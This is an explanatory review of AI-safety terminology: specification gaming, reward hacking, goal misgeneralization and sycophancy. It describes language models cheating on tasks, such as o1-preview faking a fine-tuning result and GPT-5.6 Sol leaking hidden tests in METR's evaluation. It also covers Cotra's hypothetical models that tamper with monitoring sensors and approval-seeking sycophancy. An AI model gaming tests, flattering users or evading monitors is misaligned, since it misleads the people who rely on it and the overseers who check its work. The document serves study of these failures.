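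The list became far more popular than she had expected. She thought this was because it was fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative, and concluded that safety outreach works better when people enjoy it. She also found the list useful in arguments. People shown one example tended to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, but this was harder to say after seeing fifty. Another user said that before the list existed, he had to make up examples in conversation and could not be sure they had really happened.

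None of the five reasons Krakovna gives for her list's popularity concerns the name. By her account, people were drawn to a well-kept collection of funny cases and picked up the term "specification gaming" from it. Other researchers did adopt the term. Within about a year, Manheim took his examples from her list and put specification gaming first among the failures in his abstract. But nobody can say how much the name contributed, because there was no version of the list with a duller name to compare it with.

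The closest available comparison is the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which came out a month earlier and contains some of the same stories. They presented the stories as evidence that evolution in a computer can be as creative as evolution in nature, partly to persuade biologists that digital organisms deserve study. Krakovna presented them as evidence that specifying a goal is hard. The facts are the same, but the framing could lead one reader to conclude that GenProg was ingenious and another that its tests were unsafe. Because the two collections had different authors, formats and audiences, the comparison bears more on the content of research than on its amount.

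Krakovna and colleagues later wrote that exploiting a loophole is a good sign when a researcher only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score, but a problem when the researcher wants the intended result. They contrasted two unexpected ways of meeting a specification. In one, a robot arm flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it. In the other, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues admitted that they had no objective way to tell such cases apart.

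### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. The paper also goes by the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, so even the definition has two names. It starts from two reward functions, the true one, which measures what the designer wants, and the proxy that the agent optimises. A policy is a rule that determines how the agent acts in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects. The proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It is therefore hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there is a pair π and π′ such that

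proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, and true return of π′ < true return of π.

Suppose a cleaning robot chooses one of three actions each evening. Each action has a true value, which is what the office manager would assign, and a proxy score, which comes from a camera that shows the desks well and the floor badly.

| Action | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wipe the desks only | 1 | 2 |
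| Clean the whole office | 3 | 3 |

The camera's score for wiping the desks is too high, but its scores rank the three actions correctly. If the robot must always take the same action, any change that raises its proxy score also raises the true value, so the proxy is unhackable.

The same proxy becomes hackable, with no change to the camera, if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each evening and either cleans the whole office or does nothing. Its expected true value is (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.5, and its expected proxy score is also 1.5. If it switches to wiping the desks every evening, its proxy score rises to 2 but its true value falls to 1.

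The trouble arises because expected returns are averages. Once the robot can mix its actions in any proportion, it can move gradually between policies in many directions, and unless the two rewards rank every mixture identically, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, stating that over all policies that may choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. That must exclude proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, since these plainly cannot be hacked. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the agent has only deterministic policies or a finite set of policies to choose from.

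The theorem makes reward hacking a property of almost every imperfect proxy. This is a strong result, but it makes the definition less useful to a designer, who wants to know whether the robot will end up neglecting the floor. The theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the score while making the office dirtier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). They start with a reference policy, such as what the robot does now, and consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the robot with the coin is the reference. The proxy's best policy is to clean the whole office, which has a true value of 3 against the reference's 1.5, so the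 proxy is not hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues would call it hackable, so two papers could report opposite findings about the same camera and both be right by their own definitions.

### Language models that cheat on tasks

Both definitions assume that the agent optimises the proxy. That suited older systems, because the same score shaped them and measured their performance on the task. When GenProg repaired a program, the number of tests passed decided which candidates survived. In one experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to it and every other candidate. Nobody needed to ask whether it had hacked its training signal or cheated on its task, because the two were the same.

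Developers train a language model before a user gives it a task in words, perhaps with tests that were never part of its training. Testers at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's model o1-preview to speed up a program for fine-tuning another model without changing what the program did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview changed the program so that it copied the reference model and added random noise to simulate the result of training. Other models have rewritten test code so that every answer counts as correct. By 2025 researchers commonly called this reward hacking. Pan and colleagues (2024) had already extended the term to behaviour after training, using "in-context reward hacking" for models that pursue a measure such as social media engagement.

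*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a 2026 post on an online forum, separates two meanings of the term. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens during reinforcement learning, when a model earns high reward with a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Nobody can diagnose it from the model's behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward function used in training. *Task gaming* is cheating or taking shortcuts on a task given to the model in words. It is a kind of behaviour, so an observer can recognise it without knowing what produced it.

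A model can exploit a flawed reward without cheating on a task. If the people or models who judge its answers slightly favour flattery, training will make it sycophantic. More trivially, a model might learn to overuse the word "genuinely" because its judges like it. Less obviously, a model can also learn to cheat without a flawed reward. The post cites *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which a model learned to write code that merely satisfies faulty tests even though the labels on its training outcomes were correct. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* found that training on documents about the behaviour was enough to induce it. The post also mentions speculation that flawless reward functions teach models persistence, which then turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

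The literature is mixed when sorted this way. The 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues and *Repairing Reward Functions* are about faulty training rewards. METR's 2025 report and the two papers on how cheating arises use "reward hacking" for task gaming. Papers by Anthropic and OpenAI study both at once, since the training reward in their experiments reinforced cheating on tasks. The term "specification gaming" is also used for both. The post describes a paper, evidently Palisade Research's 2025 study of models that cheat at chess, which explains the term with examples of faulty training rewards and then shows models cheating at a game assigned to them in words. The paper does not analyse training. The post's author does not accuse the researchers of an error, but thinks a reader could easily conclude that they had shown something about how the models learned.

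The larger complaint is that the word "reward" biases people towards one explanation. If cheating on a task is called reward hacking, a researcher may assume that a faulty reward taught the model to cheat and try to fix the training environments. If the cause lies elsewhere, the researcher might do better to make the model less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. Most of the ten approaches that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 change the reward or restrict the agent's access to it, so someone who inherited the term along with its remedies would be steered towards fixing the reward. The author also expects subtle cheating to do more damage in research on making AI safe than in research on making it capable, because success is harder to measure in safety work.

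The post gives no direct evidence that the word has this effect, and its own examples are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The two papers that found other causes of cheating both use the term in their titles, so it did not stop those researchers from looking beyond the training reward. It could still influence people who read less closely or are choosing a first project.

The replies were mostly friendly. One reader agreed and considered adopting the new terms, but noted that others simply say "cheating". Another quoted a footnote in which METR had already drawn the distinction. The author welcomed this but thought METR's results didn't justify attributing the cheating to training, since it could have had other causes.

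The most substantial reply was that the distinction disappears for some models. If a model fully understands its situation and knows how its training reward is assigned, earning that reward is itself a task, and hacking the reward is cheating on that task. The post's author anticipates part of this, accepting that the categories would nearly merge for a model that sought reward for its own sake, but knows of no observed example and says that a vocabulary should not assume one exists. Whether to keep two terms therefore depends partly on a forecast about future models.

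Lenat had faced a similar question about Eurisko. He saw no need to distinguish rules from metarules, which operate on other rules, because he thought a category was worth having only if it brought some new ability, clarity or power. Eurisko then made the distinction itself, partly because metarules took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. The 2026 distinction meets Lenat's standard, at least for outside testers. They seldom know what reward was used to train a commercial model, so they usually cannot tell whether it is exploiting that reward, but they can see it cheat on the tasks they set.

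### How to score a cheat

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended on how the testers scored such cheating. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other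 public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in every row. Counting cheats as successes matches the first attitude that Krakovna and colleagues describe, in which a loophole is as good as a solution. Counting them as failures reflects the view that a model should do the task as its setter meant it. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and makes the confidence interval so wide that it is almost useless.

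The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models. At 11.3 hours, according to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours it would be well ahead of both, but METR considers that figure far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

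METR's definition of cheating cannot settle how prone a model is to cheat, because, as METR notes, the prompts in the test set-up and the exact wording of tasks can also change the rate. A lower rate in a later model would not necessarily be good news. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. It said it might worry more about a model that showed much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

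## Goal misgeneralization: the same failure under two names

Examples of reward hacking accumulated for decades before it had a name. With goal misgeneralization, researchers argued for years, using several sets of terms, about AI systems that would learn a wrong goal from a sound objective before anyone trained one to demonstrate the problem. In 2021 Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported agents that did this and called the result an "objective robustness failure". In 2022 Langosco and colleagues presented the work again, with a nearly identical abstract, as goal misgeneralization. Because the behaviour stayed the same, this renaming is unusually close to an experiment on the effect of names, though much else changed too.

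### Names before examples

Public discussion of the problem goes back at least to 2016, according to Langosco and colleagues, who list "optimization daemons", "inner optimizers" and "subsystem reasoning" among the early terms. The terms that lasted came from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Training is a search for model parameters that do well on a *base objective*, such as a reward. If the trained model also searches, choosing among possible plans by an objective of its own, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The *inner alignment problem* is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective.

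Write θ for the parameters, π for a policy, B for the base objective and M for the mesa-objective. If the model pursues M perfectly, the paper's account comes to this:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)].

The first part describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores best on B. The second describes the model, which picks the policy that best serves M. M affects the first part only through the behaviour it produces. Suppose M is reaching the coin in one candidate model and reaching the right-hand end of the level in another. If every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, both models behave identically and score the same on B, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the first.

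This vocabulary caused confusion because an agent can fail in this way without being a mesa-optimizer. It might just have learned a habit of running right. Some people used "inner alignment" for any competent pursuit of the wrong thing, while others reserved it for models that search. In 2020 Hubinger published definitions to resolve the ambiguity, including "objective robustness" for the broader idea.

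The definitions did not end the confusion. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post from the summer of 2021, called them clever, but its author kept switching between two readings of one term and dreaded explaining the scheme to beginners. In the comments, one participant distinguished a system's mesa-objective from its behavioural objective, roughly the objective an observer would infer from its actions, and later said that the definitions were "exactly backwards". Rohin Shah, later first author of the other 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, also commented. He doubted that mesa-objectives, as people normally used the term, exist in actual systems, and preferred to ask how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. He traced this view to talks he had given in 2018, 2020 and 2021, but did not use the phrase "goal misgeneralization" for any of them.

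### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Two of the experiments also began as proposals in the old vocabulary. Langosco and colleagues credit one to a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett, who wanted a simple environment for showing "mesa misalignment", and another to a 2020 post in which Hubinger proposed investigating inner alignment empirically. The third used CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to test whether agents trained on some levels could handle new ones. The program could generate unlimited levels, but the coin was always at the far right, so no level could distinguish an agent pursuing the coin from one heading for the end of the level.

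Moving the coin was therefore an easy experiment from late 2018, and by 2019 people had a name for what it might reveal, but the result did not appear until 2021. Evidently, a name and a convenient test were not enough to get the work done quickly. The names probably helped eventually, since two of the three ideas came from people thinking about inner alignment. Langosco and Jack Koch had each independently thought of demonstrating the failure, and the AI Safety Camp programme brought the team together.

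An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would run through an invisible coin and used that as a baseline. They then trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more randomization helped further. This is encouraging for a designer who knows which feature is misleading the agent, but one who has not noticed that the coin is always on the right will not think of moving it.

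The team also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin there made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to move right, and the critic to value getting to the wall. It is hard to say which of these was the agent's goal, though the name "goal misgeneralization" suggests that it had one.

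In the first maze experiment, which followed Hubinger's idea, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The researchers then made the agent choose between a yellow gem, which matched the colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched the shape. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues add that this is goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Nothing in the training settled that. The reward was correct for every level the agent had seen, so whether the agent misgeneralized in this case depends on what the designer would have wanted it to choose.

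The agent failed differently in Barnett's keys and chests, where opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth a reward and collecting them all worked well. When the ratio was reversed, half the keys were worthless, but the agent still went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it got distracted by the pictures of keys in its own inventory, in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

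### How the name changed

The 2021 workshop abstract defines the failure as one in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong objective", where *out-of-distribution* means in conditions unlike its training. The 2022 abstract has the same clause with "goal" for "objective". Langosco and colleagues explain that they adopted the new term to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and having two terms for one phenomenon. The confusion could arise because most machine learning researchers use "objective" to mean the function they train on, so "objective robustness failure" sounds like a fault in that function.

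"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" credits the term to a 2022 paper by Shah and his co-authors, but it appeared under that title at a conference in July 2022, before Shah's paper was first posted on 4 October. The acknowledgements explain the order by thanking Shah for proposing the term. He presumably suggested it privately after the summer of 2021, when he was still discussing the problem in other words. Unless an earlier talk or draft turns up, the July paper was therefore the first to use the term publicly. The naming gap is about fourteen months, counting from the first preprint in May 2021. For "inner alignment" it is about minus two years, because the name came first.

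If later research grew, the new name would be only one of several possible causes. The work had also moved from a workshop to one of the main machine learning conferences. David Krueger had joined the team and proposed a formal definition, and the paper had gained new experiments. Within months, Shah's group at DeepMind published its own examples, some of them with language models, which were attracting far more researchers than platform games.

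Citation counts cannot separate these effects because the renamed paper replaced the earlier version under the same preprint record, so citations of the two titles are usually counted together. Nobody seems to have counted papers on the behaviour itself, however it was described, before and after 2022.

The older terms also stayed in use after the renaming. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey published a year later, still has a section headed "Inner Alignment" and explains mesa-optimizers and mesa-objectives. There is some reason to keep these terms, because they differ in meaning from the new one. Langosco and colleagues say that their agents do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that a mesa-optimizer might pursue the right objective by undesirable means.

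### Two definitions

Papers that use the same name define the failure differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the policy earns low reward in the new environment and acts in a goal-directed way there. To judge whether it is goal-directed, they compare two explanations of the path it takes. Either an *agent* pursuing some reward function produced the path, or a *device* following a fixed rule with no aim did. They average over possible reward functions and possible rules, weighted by prior plausibility, and check which explanation makes the path more probable. They could calculate this exactly in a small grid of squares. The two middle columns of the table give minus the logarithm of the probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

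| What the policy does | Fit as agent | Fit as device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after its starting square moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever both are | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation identifies the policy that merely got stuck, but it does not distinguish the policy with the wrong goal from the fully successful one, because both clearly pursue a goal. The definition uses reward to tell those two apart. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

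In Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. A model has a capability in a setting if it can be tuned to perform the task well there quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning.

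Shah et al.'s definition of goal misgeneralization also covers systems that were never trained on a reward for the task. In one of their five examples, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression with two unknown quantities, asking the user for each. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as what 6 was. Gopher could do the sum, and its behaviour was consistent with the goal of always asking something before answering. Langosco et al.'s definition excludes this case because it applies only to reinforcement learning agents.

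Langosco and colleagues' definition also covers some failures that Shah's excludes. Imagine an agent whose camera is too poor to see coins. Trained on the usual levels, it learns to run right, and it misses the coin when the coin is moved. Its reward is low and it is clearly heading somewhere, so Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah's definition it is a capability failure, because the intended goal requires finding the coin and no brief tuning would let the agent find a coin it cannot see.

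Shah's group found the failure in varied settings. One agent in a simulated world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and collected penalties. Another agent learned to chop trees in a world where trees regrow more slowly as fewer remain. While it was unskilled, it could chop as fast as possible without doing harm, but once it became skilled it cut down the whole forest. A third learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. Finally, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave informative answers even to questions with a harmful purpose.

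This breadth leaves "goal" with very little meaning. Nearly any regular behaviour performs *some* task well, and a habit of asking an unnecessary question is very different from the goal-directed systems that worried people in 2016.

### Work under the new name

Some later work does study the failure itself. *CoinRun* (2023) returned to the coin example and trained a standard agent on the usual levels. With the coin in random places, this agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50 percent, so most of those coins were probably just in its way. The paper then tested ACE, a method that let an agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward. In a situation where the standard agent jumped up and down forever with the coin to its left, the ACE agent went back and got it.

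*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a theory of the failure and a remedy. Developers usually train an agent to maximise its average reward over many environments. Suppose the coin is out of place in 1 percent of levels, a coin is worth 1, and an agent that always runs right misses every displaced coin. Its average reward is 0.99, against 1 for an agent that seeks the coin, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could produce either agent. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best possible result in a given level. The runner's worst regret is 1 and the coin-seeker's is 0, so minimax regret training, which minimises the worst regret, easily separates them. The paper shows that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not under minimax regret. In its grid-world tests, current regret-based methods were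 more robust than ordinary randomisation, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

The term has also entered mathematical arguments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses goal misgeneralization as a step in a proof about whether developers can get an AI system to report what it knows. The step assumes two goals that recommend exactly the same behaviour in every training situation, and at least one new situation where pursuing the second goes very badly by the standard of the first. If training might produce any capable agent that does well on the first goal during training, it might produce one that has the second. This extends the coin argument beyond games.

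Other recent works mostly treat the failure as established and build on it, sometimes less cautiously than the original researchers did. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance proposal, presents the coin, cheese and keys experiments as the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". Langosco and colleagues also write of agents that pursue the wrong goal, but they define the failure only by what an agent *appears* to optimise, and they allow that other objectives could explain the behaviour they saw. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which concerns human override of AI systems, concludes from the failure that an agent given a benign goal will not reliably do what people meant by it. The experiments show that this can happen when a proxy matches the goal throughout training, but they also show that the problem shrinks when the two differ in a few training levels.

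*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) puts goal misgeneralization and specification gaming under one heading, then discusses training that rewards the appearance of correctness, which is a flaw in the reward. It acknowledges that the evidence for one remedy, checking a model's intermediate steps, does not show that these checks would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates the two faults and uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization. But it adds that reward tampering, which Amodei and colleagues classed as reward hacking in 2016, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

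The name has spread. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers, cites both 2022 papers and the one on minimax regret. The name has produced a small research programme at most, and many more citations. Some of these come from people whose research would have gone ahead anyway. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses how its method for rejecting bad targets relates to goal misgeneralization, but says that the work "was not established on this perspective". This is what one would expect if names only label research that is already growing.

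Researchers have sometimes given a new case its own name instead of calling it goal misgeneralization. Fine-tuning on a narrow task turned out to make language models misbehave broadly, and this result became known as *emergent misalignment*. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization as an earlier example of models generalising in unintended ways.

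An experiment from August 2026 could be called either reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, the two names Langosco and colleagues had hoped to keep apart. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, a language model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and it learned to choose by position. The paper compares this with the agent that ran past the coin, and notes that the label A was correct throughout the biased training set. By Shah's test the specification was sound, so this is goal misgeneralization. But the title uses "reward hacking", so anyone searching titles for "goal misgeneralization" would miss the paper.

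## Sycophancy: a name that began in a prediction

Researchers had discussed AI systems learning the wrong goals for years before anyone trained an agent that ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. Sycophancy also began as a prediction, but researchers measured it sooner and kept the original word. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra (2021) used "sycophants" for a kind of AI model that she thought training might one day produce.

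She introduced Saints, Sycophants and Schemers through an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references, using only tests the child can think up. Saints want to help. Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. If the child asks for a five-year plan, a Sycophant with a terrible one can win by making it sound good. If the child hires whoever makes decisions as an eight-year-old would, the company will probably fail. The child stands for people training a powerful model, who mostly see only its outward behaviour. All three kinds of applicant can do well on the tests, but for different reasons.

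Cotra's examples of Sycophant models are more alarming than a chatbot that changes its answer to please a user. A financial adviser model that wins approval by making its customers money might put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model might secretly release pathogens so that it can quickly produce the vaccines. Such models might also tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to monitor them. These behaviors resemble reward hacking rather than agreement with someone's opinion, and satisfying "the letter of the instructions" is nearly the definition of specification gaming. Cotra added a motive, the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and a word for models that have it.

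### Measuring agreement

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, applied the word to something much milder. They tested language models with automatically generated questions. In the sycophancy tests, as Sharma and colleagues describe them, a user introduces himself as holding a view on, for instance, politics or philosophy, and the model answers a multiple-choice question. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the answer the user preferred.

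*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) suggests that the trend with size may arise because larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion, not because they are more inclined to please. Political questions may have no correct answer, so a model that agrees with the user on one is not necessarily wrong. The paper therefore also tested models on clearly false statements. Models that rejected such a statement when the prompt gave no opinion tended to accept it when the prompt said the user agreed with it.

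Sharma and colleagues tested whether this happened when real products answered in their own words. They used five assistants: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta.

| Task | What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem | Claimed to like it, dislike it or have written it | Commented more favourably when the user liked or had written the text, and less favourably when the user disliked it |
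| Answer a factual question, then face an objection | Doubted the answer and asked "Are you sure?" | Often apologised for correct answers; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 percent of questions |
| Answer a question that comes with a hint | Suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27 percent for Llama 2; GPT-4 held up best |
| Analyse a famous poem | Named the wrong poet | Often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the poet when asked |

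In the second task, assistants backed down from their first answers even after stating high confidence in them. The last task used 300 prompts about 15 poems. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify the poem's author repeated the error.

The researchers then looked for a cause in the human judgements that companies train on. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred, and had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs better. A statistical model then estimated how much weight each feature carried:

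P(person prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. If two answers differ only in a feature whose weight is 0.24, people choose the answer with more of it about 56 percent of the time. That is about the largest effect any single feature had. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

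That bias is modest, and training on it had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. But two kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one scored highest by Claude 2's preference model, which predicts human choices. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences could not fully explain it.

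On 266 common misconceptions, the preference model favoured a persuasive answer that endorsed the error over a bare correction 95 percent of the time. But the bare correction gave no explanation, and a similar preference model had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The model usually preferred a correction that came with reasons, although on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45 percent of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers kept them from looking anything up. The human part of the experiment therefore measured whether people can see through a good argument for a falsehood, not whether they like being told they are right.

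The naming gap is negative, by fifteen months at most, when counted from Cotra's post to Perez's measurements. This assumes that nobody had already reported a chatbot agreeing with whatever its users said. Somebody may well have, since people had been building conversational programs for decades, and a search for "sycophancy" would miss a report that used another word. The gap also depends on which sense of the word is used. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a clear example of a Sycophant in Cotra's sense, and counting it makes the gap positive, by at least eight months. It does not count in the sense that Perez measured, because the hand did not agree with anyone.

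### From a motive to a pattern

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, trace how the meaning of "sycophancy" changed. Major English dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who praises the powerful insincerely and for selfish reasons. Early writing on AI safety kept the idea of an agent with a purpose. Later research mostly dropped it and treated sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because experimenters can seldom observe intent. Sharma and colleagues fall between the two, defining sycophancy by approval-seeking but testing only for changes in the text.

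The change made sycophancy much easier to study. Cotra reported that some people had found Saints, Sycophants and Schemers too anthropomorphic, because they expected models to behave more like tools or out of habit. An experimenter can count how often a model abandons its answers without settling that dispute. The same count also works on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to please anyone.

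In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 models from five families at successive stages of training. They varied who made a wrong claim, how reliable the prompt said that person was, and how strongly the person put it. They also separated the effect of the claim from how firmly the model had held its answer. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and ranked sources in the same order as the assistants later built from it. But the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every model that had gone through the later stages. The name "sycophancy" therefore covered two behaviours with different origins, and only the second fits the explanation that models learn to win approval.

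The term "sycophancy" came with an explanation, since Cotra predicted that training on human approval would produce sycophants. Yao and colleagues note that people usually attribute the behaviour to preference training, although early measurements had found it in pretrained models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also challenges this attribution by testing models throughout training. It sensibly gives base models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat format, but a comparison with the finished assistant then changes the prompt as well as the model.

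Defining sycophancy by a model's outputs also hid the difference between a Sycophant and a Schemer. A Schemer would agree with its users for as long as that helped it through training, so a count of abandoned answers would give both the same score. A good score also doesn't show that a model is safe in Cotra's sense, since the model might correct every error about poets and still fake a financial return. One line of work stayed closer to her concern. According to Ye and colleagues, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" found that models that had learned to seek approval in simple settings went on to more strategic ways of obtaining reward, and that ordinary harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this. Researchers who thought of sycophancy only as agreement would have had little reason to look for such a link.

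### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

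OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how GPT-4o became more sycophantic. Developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had already admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Cotra had defined a Sycophant as a model that pursues short-term approval at the expense of long-term interests. The mechanism matched her prediction well, whether or not GPT-4o was itself pursuing approval.

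The company's checks failed for a related reason. It tested the new model against the old one on a small group of users, partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and those users liked the new model. A model trained for users' approval tends to do well when tested on it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

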